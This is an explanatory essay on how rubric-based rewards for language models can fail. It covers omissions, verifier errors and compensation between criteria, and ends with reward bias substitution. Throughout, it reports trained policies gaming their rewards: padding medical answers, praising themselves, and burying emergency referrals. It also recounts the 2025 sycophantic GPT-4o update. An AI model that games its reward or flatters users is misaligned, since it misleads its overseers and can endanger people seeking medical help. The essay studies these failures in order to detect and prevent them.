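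Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that university markers regularly find essays that are outstanding because of a quality that isn't among the published criteria. If the quality isn't on the list under another name, the marker can't count it, because the university has told students that only the listed criteria will affect their grades. Marking schemes for essays typically have 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler compiled more than 50 from published lists, and that collection was still incomplete.

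He doesn't think longer lists would solve the problem, because some qualities are very hard to put into words and because a list of separate parts leaves out the relationships between them. He makes an exception for tasks where the criteria cover everything people mean by quality, such as a technical method that only has to be effective, efficient and robust. His evidence comes mostly from conversations with academics, so it shows that markers recognise the problem but not how often it changes a grade.

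Sadler also gives a reason why the research on experts and formulas doesn't settle the matter for essays. Students eventually get grades and patients live for a certain time, so researchers can check which prediction was closer, but no later event shows how good an essay was. An average of several markers' verdicts is more stable than a single verdict, but it still consists of subjective judgments. Medical answers fall in between, since a doctor can check the facts but only the patient knows whether the answer frightened her.

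Markers can also hide a disagreement between their overall judgment and their scores on each criterion. Sadler describes teachers who decide on a grade first and then adjust the scores until they add up to it. Similarly, an annotator who likes a calm answer might give it an extra point for clarity if the list has no attribute for calmness. Her ratings would then match her verdict, removing the residual that could have revealed the omission.

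His suggested test for a set of criteria avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on existing scores. People try to find or write one piece that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and another that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. For the medical schema, the second might be an accurate, clear and brief answer that no patient would want to read. If people can find or write either piece, the list of criteria or the rule for combining them is inadequate.

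### Training on lists and training on preferences

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al.) compares lists with overall scores by training the same small model on several kinds of feedback. One came from a large judge model that scored responses against a checklist for each prompt. Another came from the same judge with nearly the same instructions but no checklist. A third came from a Skywork reward model, which gives each response a single score.

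| Test | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

The checklist helped on every test and always beat the same judge without one. One example, a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, suggests why. Without the checklist, the judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a good translation and gibberish in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

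The comparison with Skywork is less one-sided. The first three tests measure whether a response meets explicit constraints, which is close to what a checklist rewards. The last two measure how often a response beats another model's response overall, and Skywork did better on both. Its lead on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.4 after a correction for length, so longer answers account for part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

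Viswanathan and colleagues object to reward models partly because arbitrary scores can lead to reward hacking. But checklists also led to reward hacking in their early experiments, where the model sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. They therefore added a nearly holistic item to every checklist, at the maximum weight, which asks whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context. The checklists also did poorly on the safety part of a test for reward models, with 71.4% accuracy compared with Skywork's 93.0%, and the team warns against using them as a substitute for safety training.

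Zhang and colleagues argue that several attribute scores are harder to game than one preference score, since a policy can't get a high total by improving helpfulness and neglecting everything else. They tested this on prompts unlike those the reward models had learned from. When they added an attribute-based score to a preference score, reinforcement learning steadily improved responses, as scored by a larger reward model. But when they used the same combination to pick the best of up to 405 responses, it did worse than a preference score alone, which they again blame on the shortage of good attribute ratings. Training one network to predict both preferences and attributes worked best in both tests. That network's preference score alone did about as well as the average of all its scores, which suggests that learning about attributes can improve a holistic score even if nobody uses the attribute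 scores.

However, the larger reward model was also trained on preferences between whole responses. If people prefer confident answers for bad reasons, the model probably scores those answers higher too, and a more confident policy would count as an improvement in the experiment.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Researchers have known about the faults of holistic marking since the 1920s. Sadler lists several: a good essay makes the next one look worse, markers gradually become more lenient or severe, and what they know or assume about a student affects the grade. He sees little reason to think that scoring each criterion separately avoids these faults, because each score is a small judgment of the same kind.

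*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) looked for similar faults in ratings of language models. The models were weak by current standards, but the study was about the people rating them. One group of online workers marked 900 responses for ten types of error, and a different group rated the overall quality of the same responses from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and errors that misrepresented the request had much smaller effects.

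Many of the workers may have cared about facts but missed mistakes. Checking a fact takes effort, and the workers agreed with each other much less about factual errors (0.64 out of 1) than about refusals (0.94). Whether they missed the errors or cared little about them, a regression on their overall ratings would give accuracy a lower weight than an informed reader would want.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers compared the workers' error ratings with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. Workers missed more factual errors when the response sounded assertive and fewer when it sounded cautious. These workers had to say only whether the response contained a factual error, so asking about a single attribute did not remove the effect of tone.

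Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This could partly be because better answers deserve more confidence, and the researchers don't claim to know which way the effect runs. If experts provide a schema's correctness scores while ordinary users provide the holistic judgments, users will like confident, mistaken answers more than the schema predicts, and "sounds authoritative" will look like a missing attribute. If ordinary users provide both, some of their bias toward confident answers will be in the correctness scores instead, and it will be less likely to show up in the residuals.

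### Refusals and sustainability

Two of the strongest preferences that Movva and colleagues found with their autoencoder show how hard it can be to interpret a residual. One is Arena voters' dislike of refusals. In the pairs with the highest values for this feature, the researchers found that one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content, yet voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe one.

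Annoyance at being refused can't fully explain such votes. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowers a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, and this effect did not change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal. HH-RLHF's annotators, however, disliked responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer looking for omissions could therefore conclude from one dataset that a schema should penalise refusals and from the other that it should reward them.

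A reward model trained with the Arena votes as the standard picked the right response in only 8.9% of safety tests, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed people's choices in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, and performance on the other tests didn't measurably suffer. The reversals also changed the ratings of 16 out of 30 models on Arena's leaderboard by at least 50 points.

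The other preference is the dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment, which probably arose because the subject was irrelevant to what people had asked. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even on prompts where it matters.

Irrelevance may not fully explain the dislike, though. Its strength varied more between annotators than most preferences did, and it differed significantly with their politics and country. Some people may object to the subject itself. But annotators started their own conversations, so people with different politics may have asked about different things, and a mention of sustainability may have been more out of place in some conversations than others.

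### Telling an omission from a bias

The fact that an attribute strongly affects people's choices doesn't show that they would, on reflection, want it to count. A developer who finds such an effect can tell people about it and ask whether they endorse it. Patients who learn that they tended to choose calmer answers would probably say that calmness should count. If they learn that they chose confident answers even when these contained more errors, most would probably not want a schema to copy that preference.

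People also tend to accept whatever explanation a researcher suggests, so the developer should ask about a few attributes that had no effect on their choices. If people endorse those just as often, their endorsement means little. Another option is to give people the information they lacked and let them choose again. Suppose 60% of patients prefer the confident answer, but only 25% still do after a doctor has marked the errors in both answers. Much of the original preference then depended on not knowing about the errors. A preference for calm answers should remain after the errors are marked.

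As the Arena votes make clear, endorsement is limited because it reflects only the user's judgment. Someone who asks for instructions to commit a crime may, on reflection, be happy with a model that provides them, but the people the crime would harm had no vote. When an answer affects others, the developer has to ask them too, or decide as a matter of policy that some preferences don't count.

Experts provide a second check, but the questions they are asked need to suit their expertise. A doctor can judge whether an answer's advice is sound, while a patient is the better judge of whether it was upsetting. The biopsy study suggests asking doctors about specific features rather than relying only on their overall verdict. Since a confident tone might sway doctors too, someone could rewrite each claim in neutral language before they check it. Later outcomes, such as whether patients went for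 the scan they needed, can show whether the experts were right when such data is available.

The developer should also test whether the attribute matters where it is relevant. For sustainability, this means comparing requests about websites with requests about recycling or low-carbon travel. If the penalty disappears or reverses on the second group, the schema needs a criterion for staying on topic, not one about the environment. The developer should similarly separate refusals of harmless requests from refusals of harmful ones. People have good reason to dislike the first kind, so a schema that doesn't penalize it may well be missing something. Disliking the second kind is a different matter, and a single average across both doesn't show which refusals people dislike.

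An attribute that turns out to be a bias should stay in the regression even though it doesn't belong in the schema. Suppose each unit of clarity raises people's ratings by 2 and each unit of confident tone raises them by 1, and that tone usually rises by 0.5 with each unit of clarity. A regression without tone gives clarity a weight of 2.5, while a regression that includes both gives clarity the correct weight of 2. The developer can then keep that weight and set the weight on tone to zero.

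## How does an omission show up as reward hacking?

Training can expose an omission that nobody noticed in existing data, because a policy may raise its score in ways that worsen whatever the schema leaves out. Reward hacking can also occur because the verifier credits responses for criteria they don't meet, or because the policy earns points on easy criteria while failing one that matters far more.

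### Stronger judges with the same rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used two comparisons to separate verifier errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own machine-written rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers checked both verifiers against the majority vote of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the vote 82.9% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92.1%.

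One comparison keeps the rubric and the responses the same and changes only the judge. If the verifier credits a criterion and all three stronger models say the response doesn't meet it, the verifier has probably made a mistake, whatever else the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these mistakes every 25 training steps. For each criterion, let $N$ be 1 if the verifier credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier, let $J$ be 1 if all three stronger models reject it, and let $w$ be its weight. Then

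$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

If the policy has just gained credit for criteria worth 40 points, and the stronger models reject 26 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may have occurred because fewer new credits are genuine as real improvement slows, so the same number of random mistakes makes up a larger share of them. The scores are clearer evidence. In the medical run, GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until about the end of training, while the stronger models' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then stopped improving.

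The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, counted things the response only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed a sharper split between two judges. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same responses on the hardest HealthBench prompts. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A fixed bias can't explain this, because it would make a judge too generous or too strict by the same amount throughout. An omission can't explain it either, because both judges used the same criteria.

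In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a verifier error by adding a bonus to the reward whenever a response used a chosen shortcut, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, the policy learned the shortcut, and its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. On one dataset, the policy began to exploit a bonus for particular words at about step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the particular words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common in good answers, which may explain the difference.

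### The same judges without the rubric

In their other comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the same judges and changed whether they saw the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models judged answers from the trained model against answers from the original model on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges picked a clear winner both times on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those they chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

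A better verifier would not remove this disagreement, since the same models made both judgments. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column gives the change for the same trained model on HealthBench, whose prompts and rubrics were not used in its training.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
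| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. Conciseness, which competes with completeness for the same space, declined the most. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this kind of competition leads a system to sacrifice an omitted attribute.

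However, the judges still had a list to work from. Their instructions named the first five qualities in the table. The judges were also instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes lower than a short one with none. They could weigh the qualities as they liked in the overall score, but that score was still not a holistic judgment. It is more accurate to say that the same judges reached opposite verdicts with two different lists, only one of which included conciseness.

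The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than a higher rate of false claims. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated (−0.01). The judges' scale for factual correctness counted errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer of the same accuracy would get a lower rating. A patient might reasonably rate it lower too, since she has more false statements to act on.

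### What the rubrics rewarded

To find out why the rubrics favoured such answers, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. They made up 90.2% of the total weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to avoid false statements or other undesirable content, made up 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

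During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share for absence criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a model can add the same disclaimer to almost any answer.

It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should include than all the ways an answer could be misleading, padded or beside the point, which may be why rubrics tend to omit these faults. HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, are more balanced but still give presence criteria 76.1% of the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects on HealthBench with this balance. But the balance can't explain why the ratings in the table fell less, because the judges gave them without seeing HealthBench's rubrics. The answers to HealthBench prompts also grew less, by a factor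 of 1.7 instead of nearly 3.

Some absence criteria were on the list, so the cause could have been their low weight rather than an omission. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this, and they describe their evidence about the cause as correlational. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) later ran the missing experiments in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same medical prompts and a different verifier. The table shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred each trained model to the original.

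| Reward | Preferred to the original | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two added criteria: everything necessary, everything correct | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| The same two qualities, checked sentence by sentence | 44.0% | 4,312 |

Extra weight hardly helped, so low weight was probably not the main problem. Surprisingly, adding criteria that named the missing qualities hardly helped either. Each added criterion applied to the whole answer, and a single lapse was enough to fail it. A policy that writes 9,000 characters will almost never meet such a criterion, and if all its answers to a prompt fail, training has no difference to learn from. In the last row, the verifier checked each sentence separately, and the reward combined the share of sentences that passed with the usual rubric score so that a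 high value on one couldn't make up for a low value on the other. Dropping a single useless sentence could then raise an answer's reward. So a developer who adds a criterion and sees no improvement can't conclude that the quality was unimportant.

### How general is the reversal?

In science, the reversal was weaker. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model 37.6% of the time, much closer to half than in medicine. Ryu and colleagues found a similar 38.6%. Overall quality fell more with weaker verifiers. It dropped by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini, compared with about 1 point and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. The harm from verifier errors can thus add to the harm from omissions in the same run.

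Training on rubrics doesn't always have this result. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that two judges without the rubric scored every rubric-trained model higher than a model trained without rubrics. The gains were small, from 0.743 to 0.755 in one case. The judges were told to weigh correctness, completeness and relevance, but not length, so they might have missed the kind of damage Mahmoud and colleagues found.

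The choice of judge can matter even more than the instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared rubric-trained models with the original model in four subjects, using two judges that did not see the rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the original, 66% and 94% of the time. In creative and practical writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model. But in science, one judge preferred the original 1% of the time and the other 90%. The first seems to have given more weight to the trained model's extra completeness than to its extra length. A developer who had used only one judge would have been confident in a result that the other contradicted.

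All these judges were language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared theirs with medical and science experts and found that the judges agreed with the experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. But that check covered only whether an answer met a given criterion, not which of two answers was better overall. Nobody has shown that patients would make the same choices. The trained models were also small. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the verifier comparison with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and got similar results, but they tested the reversal only on the 7-billion-parameter model. They trained each model once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. The two later studies also found the reversal in medicine, using other verifiers and, in one case, a newer model trained three times.

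### A warning sign that misses omissions

Running three strong judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. It relies on the fact that a model can often write an answer that meets a rubric if it is allowed to read the rubric first. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculated how likely the policy was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the difference in average log-probability per token:

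$$\Delta=\bar\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\bar\ell_{\text{with rubric}}.$$

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

The gap followed the stronger judges' rubric score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped improving midway through training, at about the same time as the stronger judges' score, but GPT-4o-mini's own score did not show this. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training with an unreliable verifier.

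The gap between the policy's ordinary answers and those it writes with the rubric in view can't reveal an omission, because the rubric defines the target. If the rubric doesn't mention conciseness, the policy may write long answers with the rubric in view, and the gap will improve as its ordinary answers become long too. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until near the end of training, but when the judges didn't have the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to the final model's.

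### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

A rubric can include everything that matters and still reward a bad answer. In an invented example, a rubric for the question about the lump gives 5 points for telling the patient to see a doctor if the lump doesn't go away, and 1 point for each of ten background facts. An answer with the advice and three facts scores 8 out of 15, while an answer with all ten facts but no advice scores 10. The facts compensate for the missing advice, as the sights did for the long walk in the tour example. An answer with everything would score 15, so compensation does harm mainly when the facts are easier for the policy to learn than the advice, or when the answer can't fit both.

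*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) deals with this by giving no credit for additional criteria when a response fails an essential one. Other faults in the sum can look similar. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that the sum ignores dependencies between criteria, so an answer might earn credit for explaining how to take a drug after recommending the wrong one. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can still contribute unequally if the gap between the judge's scores for good and bad answers is wider on some criteria than on others.

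A developer can look for compensation before training. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, calculate how much of the score a response keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. When every weight is positive, this is

$$1-\frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $i$ is the core criterion with the smallest weight. In the example above, with the advice as the only core criterion, the answer keeps 67% of the score. The average for 60 rubrics written by human experts was 95%. A high figure is partly a matter of length, since a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria will always give 95%. More worryingly, in 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the two rankings, the less essential criteria tended to have the higher weights. The panel that decided what was essential consisted of GPT-5.5 playing five different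 specialists, so a real panel might disagree.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether compensation does harm in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set was specific to each question, much like the training rubrics, and the model's score on it rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The other set consisted of criteria that physicians had agreed on for common situations, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear. The score on this set, which the researchers call appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

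When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The reply met neither of the two physician criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in too much text. In another answer, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call emergency services.

Before training, the researchers had edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions to see what the rubric would pay for. On a scale of 100, the reward changed as follows:

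| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name an extra item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |

An answer that lost its key recommendation and gained an empty mention would score higher. The unnecessary test, however, left the reward unchanged because no criterion forbade it, which makes it an omission. In some cases, an omission may also explain why deleting the recommendation lowered the reward so little, since the reward barely changes whether the rubric leaves a recommendation out or gives it a tiny weight. Checking whether the recommendation is among the criteria would distinguish the two.

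### Compensation or omission?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues give for the reversal. Its main evidence comes from changing how the reward combines the criteria without changing their wording. In one version, the researchers sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it, so an isolated fact earned nothing.

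| Change to the standard rubric reward | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Halve the maximum length | 27.1 |
| Triple the weight of critical criteria and cut that of trivial ones | 25.3 |
| Group the same criteria | 34.9 |
| Have the judge read the whole list and give one score | 36.7 |
| Add one criterion about answering what was asked | 34.2 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the 28 points lost, so compensation seems to be one cause of the loss. The single overall score did slightly better, but it is weaker evidence of compensation because the judge may also have reacted to unlisted qualities.

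The last row supports Mahmoud and colleagues. Adding one general criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, helped nearly as much as grouping. The researchers mention this result but don't count the criterion as part of their method, since it requires almost the same thing as the physician criteria they use for testing. That is a fair reason not to take credit for the gain, but it also means the original rubrics were missing something the physicians cared about. With both the added criterion and rewritten groups, appropriateness reached 43.1, higher than with either change alone but still well below the original model's 54.1.

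Verifier error may also have played a part. A judge from the same family as the training verifier passed answers that the main judge failed. This happened on 27.5% of the physician criteria before training and on about 45% afterwards. Those answers may have contained the key advice, but too well hidden for the stricter judge to give credit. So all three failures were probably present, even though the experiment was designed to isolate one.

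### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

An omission of this kind has also affected a publicly released model. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

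OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model even more agreeable.

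Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk. Some of the expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the test results and the users' reactions.

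The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to consider blocking a launch because of testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good.

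On this account, the training seems to have gone wrong mainly because of the balance between signals, since the main signal had previously limited sycophancy. The omission was in the launch tests, so OpenAI didn't catch the problem in time. Neither point is based on a controlled experiment, and OpenAI calls its explanation of the training an early assessment.

The case also shows that comparing a schema with people's overall judgments can fail if the wrong people do the judging, or if they judge too soon. Users in the trial liked the flattering model, much as patients may like a confident but mistaken answer. The testers' vague discomfort was better evidence. Although it didn't identify a missing attribute, it was a reason to look for one by reading more of the model's answers before the launch.

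### Telling the three failures apart

A developer who suspects reward hacking should first check the verifier against stronger judges. If the judges reject much of what the verifier credits, the developer should fix the verifier before looking for gaps in the rubric. If the judges agree with the verifier but prefer the original model when they don't have the rubric, the cause could be an omission or compensation. The developer should then read the worst answers and check whether the rubric mentions what is wrong with them.

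Each check can miss failures. Judges without the rubric may share the verifier's biases. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one model that had learned to praise itself became much worse at following instructions, but scored slightly higher than an unbiased run on a general test in which a language model compared answers. Grouping the criteria may also change how strictly the judge applies them. The failures often occur together, so a developer may see signs from more than one column in the table below. Researchers have tested some of these signs directly, while others follow from how each failure works.

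| Check | Omission | Verifier error | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have stronger judges apply the same rubric | They mostly agree with the verifier | They reject many of the new credits | They mostly agree with the verifier |
| Follow both rubric scores during training | They rise together | The verifier's keeps rising while the stronger judges' levels off or falls | They rise together |
| Have the same strong judges compare the models with and without the rubric | They prefer the trained model with it and the original without it | They see little improvement even with the rubric | They prefer the trained model with it and the original without it |
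| Look for the fault among the criteria | No criterion covers it | A criterion covers it, but the verifier wrongly marks it as met | A criterion covers it, and the verifier correctly marks it as failed |
| Edit answers before training | Damaging the unlisted quality costs nothing | Text that only seems to meet a criterion earns credit | Easy additions earn more than dropping the critical point costs |
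| Group the same criteria so that all must hold | Little improvement | Little improvement | Clear improvement |
| Measure the self-internalization gap | It keeps improving | It stops improving or gets worse | It probably keeps improving |

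## Why can a schema pass every check on existing data and still fail in training?

A schema can predict people's judgments of existing responses perfectly and still omit something they care about. Suppose patients want medical answers to be clear and free of made-up facts, so that an answer's value is $x-2z$, where $x$ is its clarity and $z$ is the number of made-up facts. The schema lists only clarity. A developer checks it on 1,000 answers, none of which contains a made-up fact. Since $z=0$ throughout, the schema score equals the value of every answer. The explained share is 100%, every residual is zero, and no patient complains about a made-up fact.

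A model trained on the schema then finds an answer that explains the lump very clearly ($x=3$) using two invented statistics ($z=2$). The schema gives this answer a score of 3, but its actual value is −1.

The 1,000 answers came from the audit distribution, the existing responses on which a developer checks a schema or reward model. The model's new answers come from the policy-induced distribution, the responses it writes after training. In Movva and colleagues' terms, a dislike of made-up facts is not measurable on the audited answers.

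Training can make a very rare answer common. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy for a given prompt is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $R$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes the answer with invented statistics once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise writes answers with $x=1$ and $z=0$. An audit of 1,000 of its answers has about a 90% chance of missing the bad one. With $\beta=0.25$, the trained policy writes it 23% of the time. The average score rises from 1 to 1.46, while the average value falls from 1 to 0.54. With $\beta=0.2$, the policy writes it 69% of the time, and the average value is −0.38.

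### Removing one bias at a time

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this gap in reward models whose biases developers have tried to correct. Reward models often favour features such as length or a confident tone, and developers usually correct one such bias at a time. But these features are correlated, so a policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more may gain it by sounding more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their analysis covers any reward that is a single number, including a rubric score.

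They first define how much a reward depends on each feature. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ be named features of a response, such as length and confidence. A linear regression on the audited responses approximates the reward $\tilde R$ as

$$\tilde R\approx g_1\phi_1+\dots+g_K\phi_K,$$

and the coefficient $g_i$ is the reward's linear reliance on feature $i$. The standard correction subtracts that feature's contribution:

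$$M_i(\tilde R)=\tilde R-g_i\,\phi_i.$$

After the correction, rerunning the regression on the same responses gives a reliance of exactly zero on feature $i$ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the correction always passes a test on the responses used to calculate it. The coefficients may differ on other responses because real reward models are not linear. Wang, Xiong and colleagues made a similar correction when they subtracted a multiple of verbosity from ArmoRM's outputs.

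Lamparth and colleagues test a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the responses became more valuable and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to a response's value once the other features are known.

| Average value of the responses | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
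|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction subtracted too much, or because the feature carried real information. For example, longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more. A developer can tell which cause applies by trying partial corrections. If subtracting half of the length term improves on the original reward, the full correction was too large. If no partial correction helps, length probably carried real information.

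### Why no audit score can tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audited responses can reliably distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the developer knows the true value of every audited response.

The proof uses the same reward, correction and set of audited responses with four starting models. Suppose the value of a response is its accuracy, while the reward is length plus confidence plus accuracy, with each feature measured in standard deviations. The three features are uncorrelated in the audited responses, so the correction removes length and leaves confidence plus accuracy. Every audit score is the same in all four cases because the audit does not depend on the starting model.

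The outcome does depend on it. With $\beta=1$, training on the corrected reward instead of the original lowers average length by 1. It also changes confidence and accuracy, each by the negative of its correlation with length in the starting model's responses.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
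| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

This table differs from the original proof by making longer answers less confident, as they would be if the extra words were caveats. Shortening them therefore makes the model sound surer. In the original, longer answers are more confident, and confidence falls in the two middle rows. Lamparth and colleagues still count this drop as substitution, because their definition includes any change in another spurious feature, even a welcome one.

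All three features vary in these audited responses, unlike the made-up facts, so a more varied audit would not have solved the problem. The audit lacks the pattern of correlations in the starting model's own responses. If the audited responses come from that model and $\beta$ is known, a developer can predict the result of training by weighting each response by $e^{R/\beta}$. But this becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the starting model seldom writes, and it can't predict invented statistics if no audited answer contains them.

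Audits that look only at rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1.25 doesn't change which responses rank highest, but it has the same effect on training as reducing $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.2. In the example with made-up facts, that change turned a positive average value into a negative one. Corrections often change the scale of a reward, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after each correction.

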